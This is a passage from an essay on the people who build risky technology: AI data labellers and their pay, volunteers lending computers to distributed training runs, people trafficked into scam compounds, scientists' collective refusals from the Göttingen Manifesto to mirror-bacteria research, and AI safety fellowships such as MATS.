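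OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of labelling. The three dozen or so workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said the range was $1.46 to $3.74, and that the $12.50 also had to cover costs such as infrastructure and team leaders. Junior labellers earned a base salary of $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was so explicit. This premium of about 41% compensated them for distressing work rather than immoral work, since making a chatbot less abusive is a decent aim. All four workers interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally.

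At least one worker knew the client was OpenAI, because they asked its researchers how to label an ambiguous story. But Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the workers could hardly have known what product they were helping to make.

Sama ended the contracts eight months early. It said that OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories for a separate project, and that its East African team had objected. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. The four workers said their managers gave another reason, a TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. Whatever the firm's reason for withdrawing, some of its workers lost their jobs and most moved to lower-paid work without the $70 bonus. One worker recalled telling the human resources staff that the labelling "was a way to provide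 for our families".

Some workers still wanted the job after experiencing the harm themselves, which is the best argument that the work benefited them. But this may only show how poor their alternatives were, and a job can be better than unemployment and still pay too little or damage someone's health.

### Professionals who train AI

AI companies now also buy training examples from people with specialist skills. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit these people, usually as contractors. A lawyer might write a question a client could ask, an ideal answer, and a checklist for grading other answers. The AI company can train a model to imitate the ideal answer, then use the checklist to score the model's own attempts.

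Some AI training work pays very high rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor pays about 30,000 people, from doctors to cooks, by the hour.

Many data workers earn far less. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 US data workers that the union ran with the campaign group TechEquity. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. The figures may not be typical, because a union that represents such workers may hear more from unhappy ones.

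An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income when the work stops and starts. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Somebody with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones earns less than $12 an hour when all the hours are counted. A lawyer who gets five hours of work a month at $400 an hour makes $24,000 a year, hardly more than the median worker in the survey.

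Workers have little power to resist a pay cut. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. Thousands signed up. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the better-paid end of this workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, some of whom blame AI for their lack of work. In the wage model, losing a job lowers the wage a worker will accept, so if AI puts writers out of work, companies can pay them less to train AI.

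### What data workers know, and what they can do about it

Managers on many of these projects refer to the customer only as "the client", and contracts can forbid workers to name the customer even if they find out who it is. AI companies have commercial reasons for this, since the examples they buy could show competitors where their models are weak. But secrecy prevents workers from choosing between employers as Jacob Coxon did. Someone who objects to one frontier company but not another can't act on that objection without knowing which one is buying the work. Workers also can't easily use their experience to negotiate better pay elsewhere, because they can't describe it in detail.

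The platforms monitor their workers closely. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about tracking and identity checks on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

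Many workers suspect that they are helping to put people out of work. In the American survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought they were training it to replace their own. They may still be acting sensibly. Suppose a project could automate the work of 10,000 translators, each of whom would lose $30,000. One of them earns $5,000 for writing examples that raise the project's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. The expected loss is $3 to that translator but $30,000 to translators as a group. Each translator gains by accepting, even though the group would be better off if everyone refused. (The sum leaves out customers, who would gain from cheaper translation.)

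An agreement among the translators could solve this problem, but contractors who work from home under codenames can't easily find one another. They also compete with people in other countries who may accept less. The Communications Workers of America want AI companies to let data workers organise and bargain without fear of breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Some workers have instead filed class actions against Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, arguing that the companies control them too closely to treat them as independent contractors. If they win, they could gain rights such as overtime pay, but they might still not learn who the client is.

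People also have good reasons to do this work. The survey's respondents valued its flexibility, which matters to people who care for children or can't travel to an office. Some professionals enjoy it, and at the best rates it pays more than their old careers did. If AI is going to take over a worker's job anyway, the worker is better off being paid to help.

Disclosure would help most if it reached workers before they accepted a project. A platform could state who the customer is, or at least what kind of product the data is for and whether the material is distressing. Sama says an objection from staff who could see the client's request was enough to end the work. But many contractors need the money whoever the client is, so disclosure alone may only slightly change who joins.

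### Lending a computer to a training run

Companies normally train large models on thousands of chips in one place, with fast connections between them. But several groups have shown that computers in different places can train a model together over the internet. This lets people contribute without any relevant skill if they own or rent suitable hardware.

There are two main ways to divide the work. Each participant can train a complete copy of the model on different text, after which the participants combine their changes. Or each machine can hold only a few of the model's layers, do its part of the calculation, and send the results to a machine with the next layers. Corrections return along the same chain so that every machine can adjust its own layers, and machines holding the same layers average their adjustments.

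*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Participants each trained a complete copy and combined their changes. They exchanged these changes infrequently and compressed them by a factor of more than 146 so that training could work over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join in principle, but each participant used eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which few people have at home. *Agora* (2026) instead divides the model's layers between machines. In a 40-day public run, 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and a few of the operators' machines trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters.

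Home computers often go offline, so the software has to keep working when they do. *Go With The Flow* (2025) treats this as a routing problem, in which the system looks for the most efficient path through the available machines for each small batch of text.

People may volunteer their machines for some projects, while other projects pay them. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a system on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, in which checkers called validators measure how much work each machine does, and participants receive tokens in proportion to that work. An earlier scheme on the same network gave the whole reward to the winner, which encouraged people to keep good models to themselves.

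A participant's profit depends on the price of the token and the cost of running the machine. A computer that draws 500 watts for 40 days uses 480 kilowatt-hours, which costs $72 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The reward depends on the amount of work, not on whether the model is useful or harmful, so a participant who cares only about tokens has no reason to ask what the model is for.

Judging by the design of these systems, most participants could refuse to take part if the organisers of such a run wanted to build a model for fraud, but few could stop them.

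| Who objects | What they could do | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of one machine | Switch it off | Almost none, because other machines take over the work |
| Many owners at once | Leave together | A slower or less stable run, until the software adapts or new people join |
| The organisers | Change the training text or end the run | Probably stops it, unless others copy the software and continue |
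| A contributor, after publication | Nothing | None, because anyone can adapt the published model |

In *Agora*'s tests on smaller models, training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging step, and it recovered fully once the software removed the failing machines. If the same threshold applied to the public run, around 50 of the 330 contributors would have had to withdraw at once to disrupt it, and the disruption might not have lasted.

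Contributors would also need to know that something was wrong. An open project can announce its training text, as *Agora* did with a collection of educational web pages. But a machine in the middle of the chain handles only long lists of numbers, so its owner could not easily check this. A model's harmful purpose may also appear later. The *Covenant-72B* team published its model under a licence that allows almost any use, and turned it into a chatbot with a short extra stage of training. A fraudster could add a different stage long after the contributors had switched off their machines.

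The case for these projects is that they make AI less dependent on a few companies. Someone who worries about concentrated power could reasonably help for that reason, and might regard a frontier company as the harmful project. Their openness also makes misuse harder to prevent, since no single company can turn away a bad customer. The published evidence comes from engineers measuring speed and model quality, so it shows that people will lend machines to such a run but does little to explain why.

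### False job offers and forced work

Recruitment into the scam compounds of Southeast Asia depends much more on deception. UN Geneva (2026) cites an estimate that at least 300,000 people work in the region's scam operations. The UN human rights office's *A Wicked Problem* (OHCHR, 2026) examines how people get there, using interviews with 19 survivors from ten countries along with other testimony and reports.

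Recruiters usually promise an ordinary job. They offered the survivors work as programmers, interpreters, salespeople, waiters or drivers. Some held several interviews and set typing tests over Zoom. Recruiters promised trial periods and the freedom to leave, and they learned to keep the advertised salaries believable. They then hurried people into departing within days. One family mortgaged its farm and took out a bank loan to pay a recruiter $3,000, which made it harder for the recruit to back out. Survivors saw a written contract only after entering the compound, where guards and locked gates kept them in.

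Many survivors took the job partly because they trusted the person who told them about it. Seven of the 19 were recruited by someone they knew and trusted, and another seven first heard about the job from such a person. Some of these contacts believed the offer was real. Others were under pressure themselves, because compounds offered money or even release to people who brought in replacements. In a separate study of 62 survivors, 79% had found the job through acquaintances.

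Eleven of the 19 had a graduate degree, and 14 were actively looking for better work. Thirteen said the promised salary was a very important reason for accepting, or the most important one. With so few people, these proportions could easily be different in another sample, and the interviews include only people who got out. But the accounts agree with one another and with other investigations. A Kenyan court also ruled for a survivor who sued the recruitment agency that had promised him a customer-service job in Thailand.

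It isn't always clear whether someone was deceived or consented. One man from Myanmar, who was unemployed and in hiding after joining a protest movement, accepted a job even after learning that it involved scamming, because he saw no other option. OHCHR finds that even among people who expected to commit fraud, most did not expect imprisonment and violence. The argument that such work benefits the workers is very weak. Although most of those interviewed received some wages, nobody received the full amount promised, and some had to pay thousands of dollars to leave.

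AI may make this recruitment easier. It can write convincing adverts in many languages, and OHCHR cites evidence that criminals use it to search social media for people in financial trouble.

Governments have tried warnings, visa restrictions, raids and sanctions. Fifteen of the 19 survivors had never heard of scam compounds, which suggests that more publicity could help, but one Chinese survivor had signed warnings about trafficking without reading them. Visa restrictions pushed some people onto more dangerous routes. Raids on the border between Thailand and Myanmar freed about 7,000 people in early 2025, but observers say that compounds often reopen or move afterwards and quickly find new workers. Freeing people is still worth doing for their sake, even if it barely reduces fraud.

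In 2025 Southeast Asian governments also adopted a guideline against punishing trafficked people for crimes their captors made them commit. If police follow it, victims will have less to fear from asking for help. OHCHR also suggests that social media platforms verify job adverts and that governments make it easier to migrate safely for work. These measures seem promising because they would help people before they borrow money or cross a border.

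### What these recruits share with researchers

Pay and friends attract people at every level. The three founders who returned to OpenAI together and the villagers who travelled together to a supposed office job all went with people they trusted. Data workers can tell themselves, as engineers do, that someone else will do the job if they refuse. They are often right, because thousands of people may be waiting for the same task. People can also lend a computer to an open project because they believe in it, much as others join a company for its mission.

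Debt, overdue rent and a parent's medical bills are much more likely to draw in people with few other sources of income. A researcher with savings can take a month to compare two companies, or resign before any shares vest. Someone who has applied for 100 jobs without success may accept the first offer within a day. Offering that person a safe job that pays nearly as well will probably do more to dissuade them than explaining the ethical objections.

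Companies that end harmful work could also protect the people doing it. Sama's contracts had about eight months left. Paying the $70 monthly bonus to all three dozen workers for that time would have cost about $20,000.

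## Pledges, boycotts and moratoria among scientists

Scientists meet at conferences, read the same journals and usually know who works where, so those who want to refuse a project together can find one another more easily than data workers can. Several times since the Second World War, scientists have used these connections to try to keep a whole profession out of a project.

The smaller the share of qualified people a project needs, the more of them must refuse before it runs short of staff. Suppose 1,000 people have the right skills. If the project needs 50 of them, it runs short only when more than 950 refuse. If it needs 600, a boycott by 500 of the 1,000 leaves it 100 people short.

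Four conditions make a joint refusal more likely to work:

- Most of the profession agrees that the work is wrong. Otherwise the employer hires the people who disagree.
- Few employers are able to do the work, so it can't simply move elsewhere.
- People who refuse have other work to go to. Western governments later acted on this idea when they gave Russian weapons scientists grants for civilian research.
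- Other people can see who has refused and who has broken ranks. Reading the ACM's code of ethics made no measurable difference to software developers' answers, but no colleague was watching what they chose.

### Eighteen nuclear scientists in West Germany

In 1957 the West German government wanted tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, for its new army. Nuclear physicists, including Otto Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, first tried to prevent this in discussions with the government (University of Göttingen, *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*). On 12 April they and their colleagues published a statement warning that a single tactical weapon would have an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb (University of Göttingen, *The Manifesto*). The eighteen signers also refused to take any part in making, testing or using atomic weapons (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957,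 *Göttingen Declaration*). They promised to go on working on peaceful atomic energy.

The group of eighteen included Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, and several others who had worked on Germany's uranium research during the war. A West German bomb programme would have struggled without them. They gave up little by refusing. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer rebuked them in public, but they were established scientists with secure posts, and nobody had asked them to build a bomb.

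West Germany never built a nuclear weapon, but the eighteen scientists can't take much credit, because the government had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make any. The plan they objected to involved American warheads. Parliament approved it in 1958, and the warheads stayed under American control.

The signers may also have had more than one reason for acting. In a dissertation, Lorenz treats the declaration partly as public relations for nuclear physicists and describes the signers as acting together from different motives.

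### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the altered bacteria could infect people. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that Berg agreed to postpone the experiment because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe.

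One laboratory's restraint did not hold back the field. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria. Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz had been unable to do her own cloning experiment because of the safety concerns. She lost the chance to be first, although Morrow's experiment may have been safer than hers would have been because he did not use a tumour virus. Cohen and Boyer later secured the patents on the method, and Mertz's contribution went largely unrecognised.

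In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause some of this research. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, they wanted to stop only the experiments they thought most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The pause lasted about seven months, until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California decided in February 1975 that the research could continue under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments they required a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

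Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists "universally observed" the pause, although many disliked it. He was well informed but hardly neutral, and nobody inspected every laboratory. Even so, compliance was probably high. Biologists had plenty of other experiments to do, and they would have gained little from a forbidden result they couldn't publish. The NIH also funded the great majority of this research in the United States and could withdraw the money.

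Commercial interest made restraint harder. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer's company, Genentech, was founded in 1976. Yi notes that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the new rules in the race to clone the gene for insulin. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them.

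The feared dangers never appeared. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments over the following 30 years without a documented hazard to public health. The pause delayed useful work that appears to have been harmless, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1974, and seven months was a short time to wait to learn more.

### The pledge against "Star Wars"

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", began in 1983 as a plan to defend the United States against Soviet nuclear missiles. In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to refuse its money. The central promise, as quoted by the American Physical Society, was "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

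By May 1986 about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge. Organisers estimated that the signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Kogut later put the total at nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*.

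The boycott seemed to have little effect on SDI. The programme's university office told the Los Angeles Times that it had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. Another 2,700 applicants could have withdrawn and the office would still have had enough proposals to use its budget, though perhaps not enough good ones. SDI's chief scientist said that most of the signers worked in irrelevant fields. He had an interest in playing down the boycott, but even one of its organisers, Lisbeth Gronlund, conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

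Engineers were often among those who did not join the boycott of Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) research. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed the petition by September 1985, but *Physics Today* reported that it had made less progress among engineers there. At Cornell, between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. An officer in the programme pointed out that very little of its research was basic science anyway.

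A professor with other grants risked little by signing the pledge. That risk might have grown, because a senior Pentagon official told the Senate that he didn't want research money to go to outspoken critics of the department's aims. Staff at government and industrial laboratories had more to lose because they seldom chose who funded their work. For some, a pledge would have amounted to a promise to resign. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* describes a separate letter for these staff, which asked Congress to limit the programme but did not commit them to refuse anything.

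Physicists were also less united than the number of signatures implies. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. But 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. Many evidently opposed building the system but did not think it wrong to study the problem.

Some colleagues disliked the pressure to sign. Jack Ruina had deep concerns about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restraining university research. Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI work from the campus, but they dropped the idea. A university vice-president thought they had realised that a ban would set a dangerous precedent.

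Work on SDI also had its attractions. The Scientist's *So They Say* lists hard physics problems, enormous funding, and the comfort of working on a defensive weapon. It also reports that Peter Hagelstein, who designed the X-ray laser that helped inspire SDI, resigned from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. It's hard to say whether his resignation mattered more than a thousand signatures from people who would never have applied to work there.

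The signers hoped to persuade Congress and the public, so whether SDI filled its posts may be the wrong test of the pledge. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that they could have refused the money silently if refusal had been their only aim. Judged as persuasion, the pledge may have done some good, but it was one of many influences. SDI became what *Discursive Choices* describes as a dramatically enlarged research programme, but never a working shield. The government replaced it with a more limited missile-defence programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

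### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody can make one yet, and in December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued against trying in *Confronting risks of mirror life*.

Two of the 38 authors explain the danger in Think Global Health. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably struggle to attack mirror bacteria. These bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and perhaps plants.

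Some of the authors had worked towards this goal themselves, including Kate Adamala, who had tried to develop mirror cells and changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. To the authors' knowledge, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria has stopped. After another meeting at Asilomar, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

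The scientists agree to an impressive degree, but they haven't yet faced much temptation to continue. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports estimates that mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away. Nobody has had to abandon a nearly finished organism or a profitable company. The scientists who stopped can also still study individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs and can't reproduce. But better methods for making those molecules could gradually make a whole mirror cell easier to build. A scientific advisory board to the United Nations warned in March 2026 that such progress could widen the range of people able to attempt it.

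The scientists therefore asked governments to turn their restraint into policy, and the United States has partly done so. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for creating mirror organisms. A researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Institutions that take federal money must also report annually any such work that someone else pays for. But the policy doesn't forbid privately funded laboratories from doing the research, and banning them from it would require a new law.

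### Military work at AI companies and universities

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and around a dozen resigned. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Google let the contract expire and published principles for its use of AI, including a promise not to develop technology designed to cause harm.

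Google met its staff's demands over Project Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. In February 2025 Google also removed its commitment to stay out of weapons and surveillance. Its revised principles include human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they still allow a good deal of military work.

Another campaign in 2018 targeted a university, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), which had opened an AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. More than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries threatened to stop visiting KAIST, receiving its visitors or working with its staff. KAIST's president quickly replied that it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. The researchers had given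 up almost nothing, and KAIST may have given up little as well, since it denied ever having planned such weapons and did not have to close the centre.

That July, more than 2,400 individuals and about 160 companies and organisations signed a broader pledge arranged by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Most of them did not make weapons, so they gave up little by signing, and nobody was assigned to check whether they kept the promise. By the end of 2025, governments had still not agreed on a treaty banning such weapons.

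The most recent dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter in 2026 asking their companies to refuse the same uses. TechRadar reported that both companies were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

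The signers believed the government was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that another would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". This diagnosis is sensible, because if each company wrongly expects its rivals to accept a contract, all of them may accept it, even though each would have refused had it known the others would refuse too. But the letter revealed the opinions of employees, not those of the executives who sign the contracts. The signers urged their employers to refuse, but did not promise to stop work themselves.

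### The cases compared

| Case | Agreement that the work is wrong | Few employers able to do it | Other work for those who refuse | Refusals or breaches others can see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West German weapons, 1957 | Strong among leading nuclear scientists | Yes, only the state | Plenty | Yes, in a small field | No German bomb, but the disputed plan went ahead |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Broad support for a pause, with loud dissent | Many laboratories, but one main US funder | Plenty | Mostly, through publication | The pause held until scientists agreed on rules |
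| SDI, 1985–86 | Strong in physics, weaker in engineering | No, many universities, laboratories and contractors | Easy for professors, hard for laboratory staff | Signatures yes, secret work no | Research continued |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Very strong | Nobody can do it yet | Plenty | Partly, through grants and papers | All known work stopped |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Divided | No | Plenty | Yes, after the protest | Google left and others took over |
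| KAIST, 2018 | Strong among the signers | One target, but other institutions could do the work | Unaffected | Partly | KAIST promised not to build such weapons |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Strong among the signers | No, many arms makers | Plenty | Rarely | No treaty by the end of 2025 |

The number of signatures is a poor guide to whether a pledge succeeds. More than 6,500 people signed the pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative, but the programme still had ten proposals for every grant, while 11 scientists started the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. The more successful refusals were narrow. Biologists gave up a few kinds of experiment and continued the rest of their work, and a funder could support the pause.

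Seven cases are too few to work out how much each condition contributes. Other work was available in nearly all of them, for example, so its availability can't explain why some succeeded and others failed, though it may still be necessary. The SDI organisers didn't ask for or get the same pledge from laboratory staff who might have had to resign.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Frontier AI development clearly does not meet the condition of agreement. Researchers in the UCL survey were divided even about whether to develop AI as quickly as possible. Those who opposed doing so did not necessarily think it wrong to work at a frontier company. Many physicists likewise opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative but approved of research on it, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" stayed in their jobs.

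The number of employers is more favourable to a boycott, because only a few companies can train the most capable models and they need a large share of the people who know how. If they need 600 of 1,000 such specialists, even a boycott by a minority could hurt them. But these companies compete across national borders, they can train new specialists, and AI agents can do more of the work every year. They also have many investors, so no single funder could cut off the money as the NIH could in 1975.

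Many frontier researchers could easily find other work at universities, ordinary software firms or independent safety organisations. Leaving may cost a researcher millions of dollars in unvested shares, a far greater sacrifice than a physics professor made by not applying for one more grant. Most would still be financially comfortable.

Colleagues can easily see whether someone has joined a frontier company, but it is harder for them to see what that person does there. Someone who promises to avoid capabilities research could technically keep the promise by moving to a safety team, even if the work there also helps the company sell its models. A pledge not to work for a particular company would be much easier to check, but it would keep out people whose work there might reduce the danger.

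A general boycott of frontier AI therefore looks unlikely to succeed at present, but a refusal to do specific kinds of work has better prospects. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 mostly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 letter shows that employees of competing companies can publicly agree on at least some limits. A company could still give a military contract to a small team of willing staff, so the objectors would need either almost everyone's support or some influence over the company's decision.

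Researchers could reduce the risk of going first by making their promises conditional. Each could tell a trusted outsider that they will stop one specified kind of work once 300 researchers at competing companies have promised the same. If only 40 sign, nobody has to resign. However, a threshold low enough to reach might be too low to affect the companies.

### Remembered successes and careless replacements

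Historians and scientists tend to remember the refusals that worked. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the Asilomar meeting "near-mythic", and much of its reputation comes from people who were there. A pledge that attracted few signatures and changed nothing probably left little or no public record, so the success rate is likely to be lower than the famous cases imply. Some successes also go unrecorded, since a project that never started because every suitable person quietly said no would leave little evidence.

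Accounts of Asilomar as a success can leave out its critics' main objections. Yi describes complaints that the participants treated genetic engineering as a technical problem of laboratory safety and excluded many of the people it might affect. The participants also said little about how commercial biotechnology would affect universities. When scientists agree among themselves, they may have agreed only on the question that is easiest for them to answer.

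A more practical objection is that refusal leaves the work to less careful people. This may have happened with Project Maven, since Google's departure removed thousands of employees who had shown they would object to misuse. The SDI pledge could have had the same effect if the most sceptical physicists left the programme to its enthusiasts. Nobody has compared the work that was done with the work the refusers would have done, so this remains a reasonable suspicion in both cases.

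The objection is strongest where a careful worker can make the result safer. With mirror bacteria, that seems nearly impossible. A conscientious biologist could design a bacterium that needs a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone with moderate training could remove that safeguard, according to an article in Think Global Health. Having careful people build the first one would therefore do little good. In frontier AI, people who secure a model against theft or test it before release can still make it safer, so a boycott that took them away would do harm that the biologists' refusal does not.

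## What training and redirection programmes achieved

Refusing a job is easier for someone who has another one to go to. AI safety fellowships offer researchers an alternative by training them for safety work and introducing them to potential employers. After the Cold War, Western governments tried to keep former Soviet weapons scientists away from hostile states by paying them to do civilian research. The organisers of these programmes know how many people took part, but much less about what those people would have done otherwise.

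### How a fellowship works

MATS is a non-profit that runs full-time research fellowships in AI safety, mainly in Berkeley and London. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the rest, and applicants for experimental research received a score of

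0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

Here R is research skill, T is technical skill (a mix of machine learning, software engineering and mathematics) and S is soft skills. The roughly 600 people with the highest scores then applied to particular mentors, whose teams ranked the applicants.

MATS multiplied R by 0.85 for people whose background was adjacent to the research they wanted to do, and by 0.60 for people whose background was distant. A research score of 80 therefore added 40 points for someone with directly relevant experience but 24 for someone with distant experience. This is sensible if the aim is good research within a few months, but it favours people who have already started on similar work, and they are probably the most likely to enter the field without a fellowship.

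Fellows in MATS's winter 2027 programme will spend 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Redwood Research. MATS will pay them $6,400 a month, cover their housing, meals and travel, and give those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows develop the research with their mentors and become more independent over time. More than 80% then receive an extension of six to 12 months. In its autumn 2026 terms, MATS offered $7,680 a month for the extension. MATS decides who receives one based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review, in which neither side knows who the other is.

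The stipend is equivalent to about $77,000 a year, far less than frontier AI companies pay. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, and most named their mentors and fellow participants as a major part of the programme's value.

MATS helps fellows find jobs mostly through the people they meet and the work they produce. In a later survey, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. A fellow whose mentor works at Anthropic may well end up there, so the programme can lead people into a frontier company or give them a reason to work elsewhere.

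### Where the fellows went

The 2024 survey covered people from the first four MATS programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. MATS received answers from 72 of them (46%). Of these, 56 people (78%) were working on alignment or control, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent alignment researchers. One person (1.4%) was working or interning on AI capabilities.

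MATS originally reported the capabilities figure as 7%, or five people, and later corrected it. Two of the five had not completed a programme early enough to be included in the survey. Two more of the five first answered in September 2024, too late to be counted in the statistics. Including those two would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argues that this would be misleading because several other alumni also answered late.

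The count of three may be too high or too low, depending on what counts as capabilities work. MATS published the three alumni's job descriptions. One worked on pretraining at Anthropic, another on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third on start-ups intended to improve AI safety. The third job sounds like safety work, so the count may be too high. It may be too low because alumni on the safety teams of frontier companies generally describe their work as alignment, regardless of whether their research also improved the companies' products.

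In a March 2026 discussion of the essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter who wrote of "our alumni" said that MATS's long-term career data showed eight people in safety roles for every one in capabilities. MATS also says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If both figures are right, about 10% work in capabilities, or around 45 of the 446 people who had been fellows by early 2026.

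Another researcher looked up 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS and the Centre for the Governance of AI's fellowship. He estimated that 4.5% of them, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies but not on their safety teams. He said the share working in AI safety was very similar to MATS's own figure. He made these estimates quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide what counted as safety work, and described them as a rough guide.

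| Data | People covered | Capabilities or similar jobs | Safety jobs for each such job |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | 1.4% | 56 |
| The same survey with two late answers | 74 | 4.1% | About 19 |
| Review of nine fellowships | 647 | 4.5%, counting only frontier companies | About 18, if 80% work in safety |
| MATS career data, cited in 2026 | Not stated | About 10%, if 80% work in safety | 8 |

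All the ratios favour safety, but they differ by a factor of seven, partly because of how the categories are defined. The 4.5% figure would count a lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI but not a capabilities researcher at a small start-up.

### Missing answers and overlapping categories

About 85 of the alumni whom MATS surveyed in 2024 did not answer. Alumni who had left the field may have been less interested in replying, or embarrassed to say what they were doing. If only 39% of non-respondents worked in alignment (half the rate among respondents) and 10% worked in capabilities, the ratio of alignment to capabilities workers among all the alumni would have been about nine to one rather than 56 to one. Non-response could therefore explain nearly the whole gap between the survey and the later figure, though nobody outside MATS can check whether it does.

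MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. In its 2026 analysis, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Most respondents came from recent programmes, so their current jobs show little about where they will be in five years.

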